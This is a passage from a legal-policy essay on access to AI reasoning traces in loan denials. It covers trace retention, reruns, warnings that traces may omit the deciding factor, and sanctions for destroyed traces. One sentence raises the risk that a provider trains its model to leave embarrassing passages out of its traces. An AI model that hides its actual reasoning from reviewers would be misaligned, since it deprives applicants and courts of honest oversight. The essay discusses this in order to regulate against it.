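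| If the trace is silent | She may drop a good claim | The same, and editing may be the cause | The expert can ask for reruns | Tests can still reveal the factor | No effect |
| If the trace is misleading | She can't test it | She gets only a warning | The expert can test it | Tests should expose the error | No effect, but the justification may mislead |
| If someone deleted the trace | She gets nothing | A summary may survive | The court may impose a sanction | Auditors lose part of the sample | No effect, if the file and model survive |

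### Where the rules conflict

Giving everyone the raw traces would help the current applicant most, but could make later applicants' traces less informative. A protective order restricts who can see the traces, but not every applicant can afford to use one.

Providers and lenders would also want different rules. A provider would prefer written reasons, which reveal nothing about how its model works. A lender might prefer to show one expert a trace in confidence, because under VERDICT, each rejected applicant would learn a threshold from the lending policy, and a rival could work out the whole policy from a few hundred refusal letters.

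Written reasons can also hide a mistake that the trace would reveal. If the model misread the applicant's income and the loan officer then wrote the justification from her file, he would probably use the correct figure without noticing the model's error. VERDICT avoids this problem because the decision comes from the recorded values.

Audits and individual access can't easily replace each other, because audits are used to find patterns across many decisions, while a trace concerns only one. A legislature could adopt both, since neither interferes with the other.

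In the United States, a complete ban on access would require lawmakers to create a new privilege for traces, because discovery already covers relevant records that aren't privileged. A duty to give reasons and allow reruns could instead reduce the number of people who need to ask for a trace.

### Supporting rules

Any scheme that relied on traces would need a duty to keep them from the moment of the decision, since a provider may delete a trace before the applicant reads her notice. Regulation B's 25-month retention period would be long enough, but it binds the lender and doesn't clearly cover the raw trace. The duty should also cover the prompt, the settings and access to the model version, since nobody could rerun the applicant's file without them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log that reveals later tampering and presents a working prototype.

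Customers will object that longer storage puts their data at risk. To address this, the lender could store the encrypted trace while the provider keeps only the means to decrypt it. The provider could then delete its own copy of the loan file. A retention duty might also persuade lenders to turn reasoning off, which would leave no trace to keep. According to Failure First, an AI safety research project, no court has tested whether a provider can rely on contract terms that disclaim any duty to keep traces.

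Whenever one side relies on a summary, the other side's expert should get the raw trace too. A party can already request both in discovery, but no law discussed so far requires a provider to supply them together. Providers will object that the trace contains trade secrets, but a judge can address this by redacting particular passages.

The raw trace should come with a warning that it may omit the factor that decided the outcome. Even researchers need this reminder, since Barez and colleagues found that about 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on traces relied on them to explain models in ways that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. References to rules need the same caution, because *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns against treating a model's legal citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning. American judges can already give juries such warnings, but no rule requires them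 to. A warning may do little to offset a vivid sentence in the trace, so the expert should also report how often the model's traces omit or wrongly mention a factor, if anyone has measured it.

Whenever a trace is disclosed, the model should be rerun on both the original file and an altered one. Federal discovery rules already let parties request testing of electronic information, including information held by outsiders such as the provider. But the provider may have retired the model by then, and it can object to the burden. A court can split the cost, as one did in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, where an employee suing for discrimination had to pay part of the cost of restoring her employer's emails. Both sides should agree beforehand on the changes to the file and the number of runs, so that neither can keep testing until it likes the result.

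A ban on training with disclosed traces would have to stop recipients from using them to build a competing model, which a protective order can already forbid. It would also have to stop the provider from using them to teach its own model to leave out embarrassing passages, which none of the laws discussed so far clearly prevents. The provider should still be free to correct the discrimination itself. Like the broader ban discussed earlier, this one would need inspections and couldn't prevent every change in what models write.

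The last rule would penalize a lender for destroying a trace. Rule 37(e) rarely covers routine deletion before anyone complains. A statute could instead let the court presume that a missing trace supported the applicant if the lender had a duty to keep it and failed to. The lender could then try to rebut that presumption by rerunning the model.

That presumption would often be wrong about the missing text. In the earlier rerun example, the chance that her address was decisive was 33% to 41%. At the same rates of true and false mentions, only about 9% to 11% of such traces would give the neighbourhood as a reason. The presumption is therefore justified as a deterrent, and it should be weaker when the loss was accidental. A lender that kept its encrypted copy should be able to recover its losses from a provider that destroyed the key. Otherwise the lender would pay for a deletion it couldn't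 prevent.
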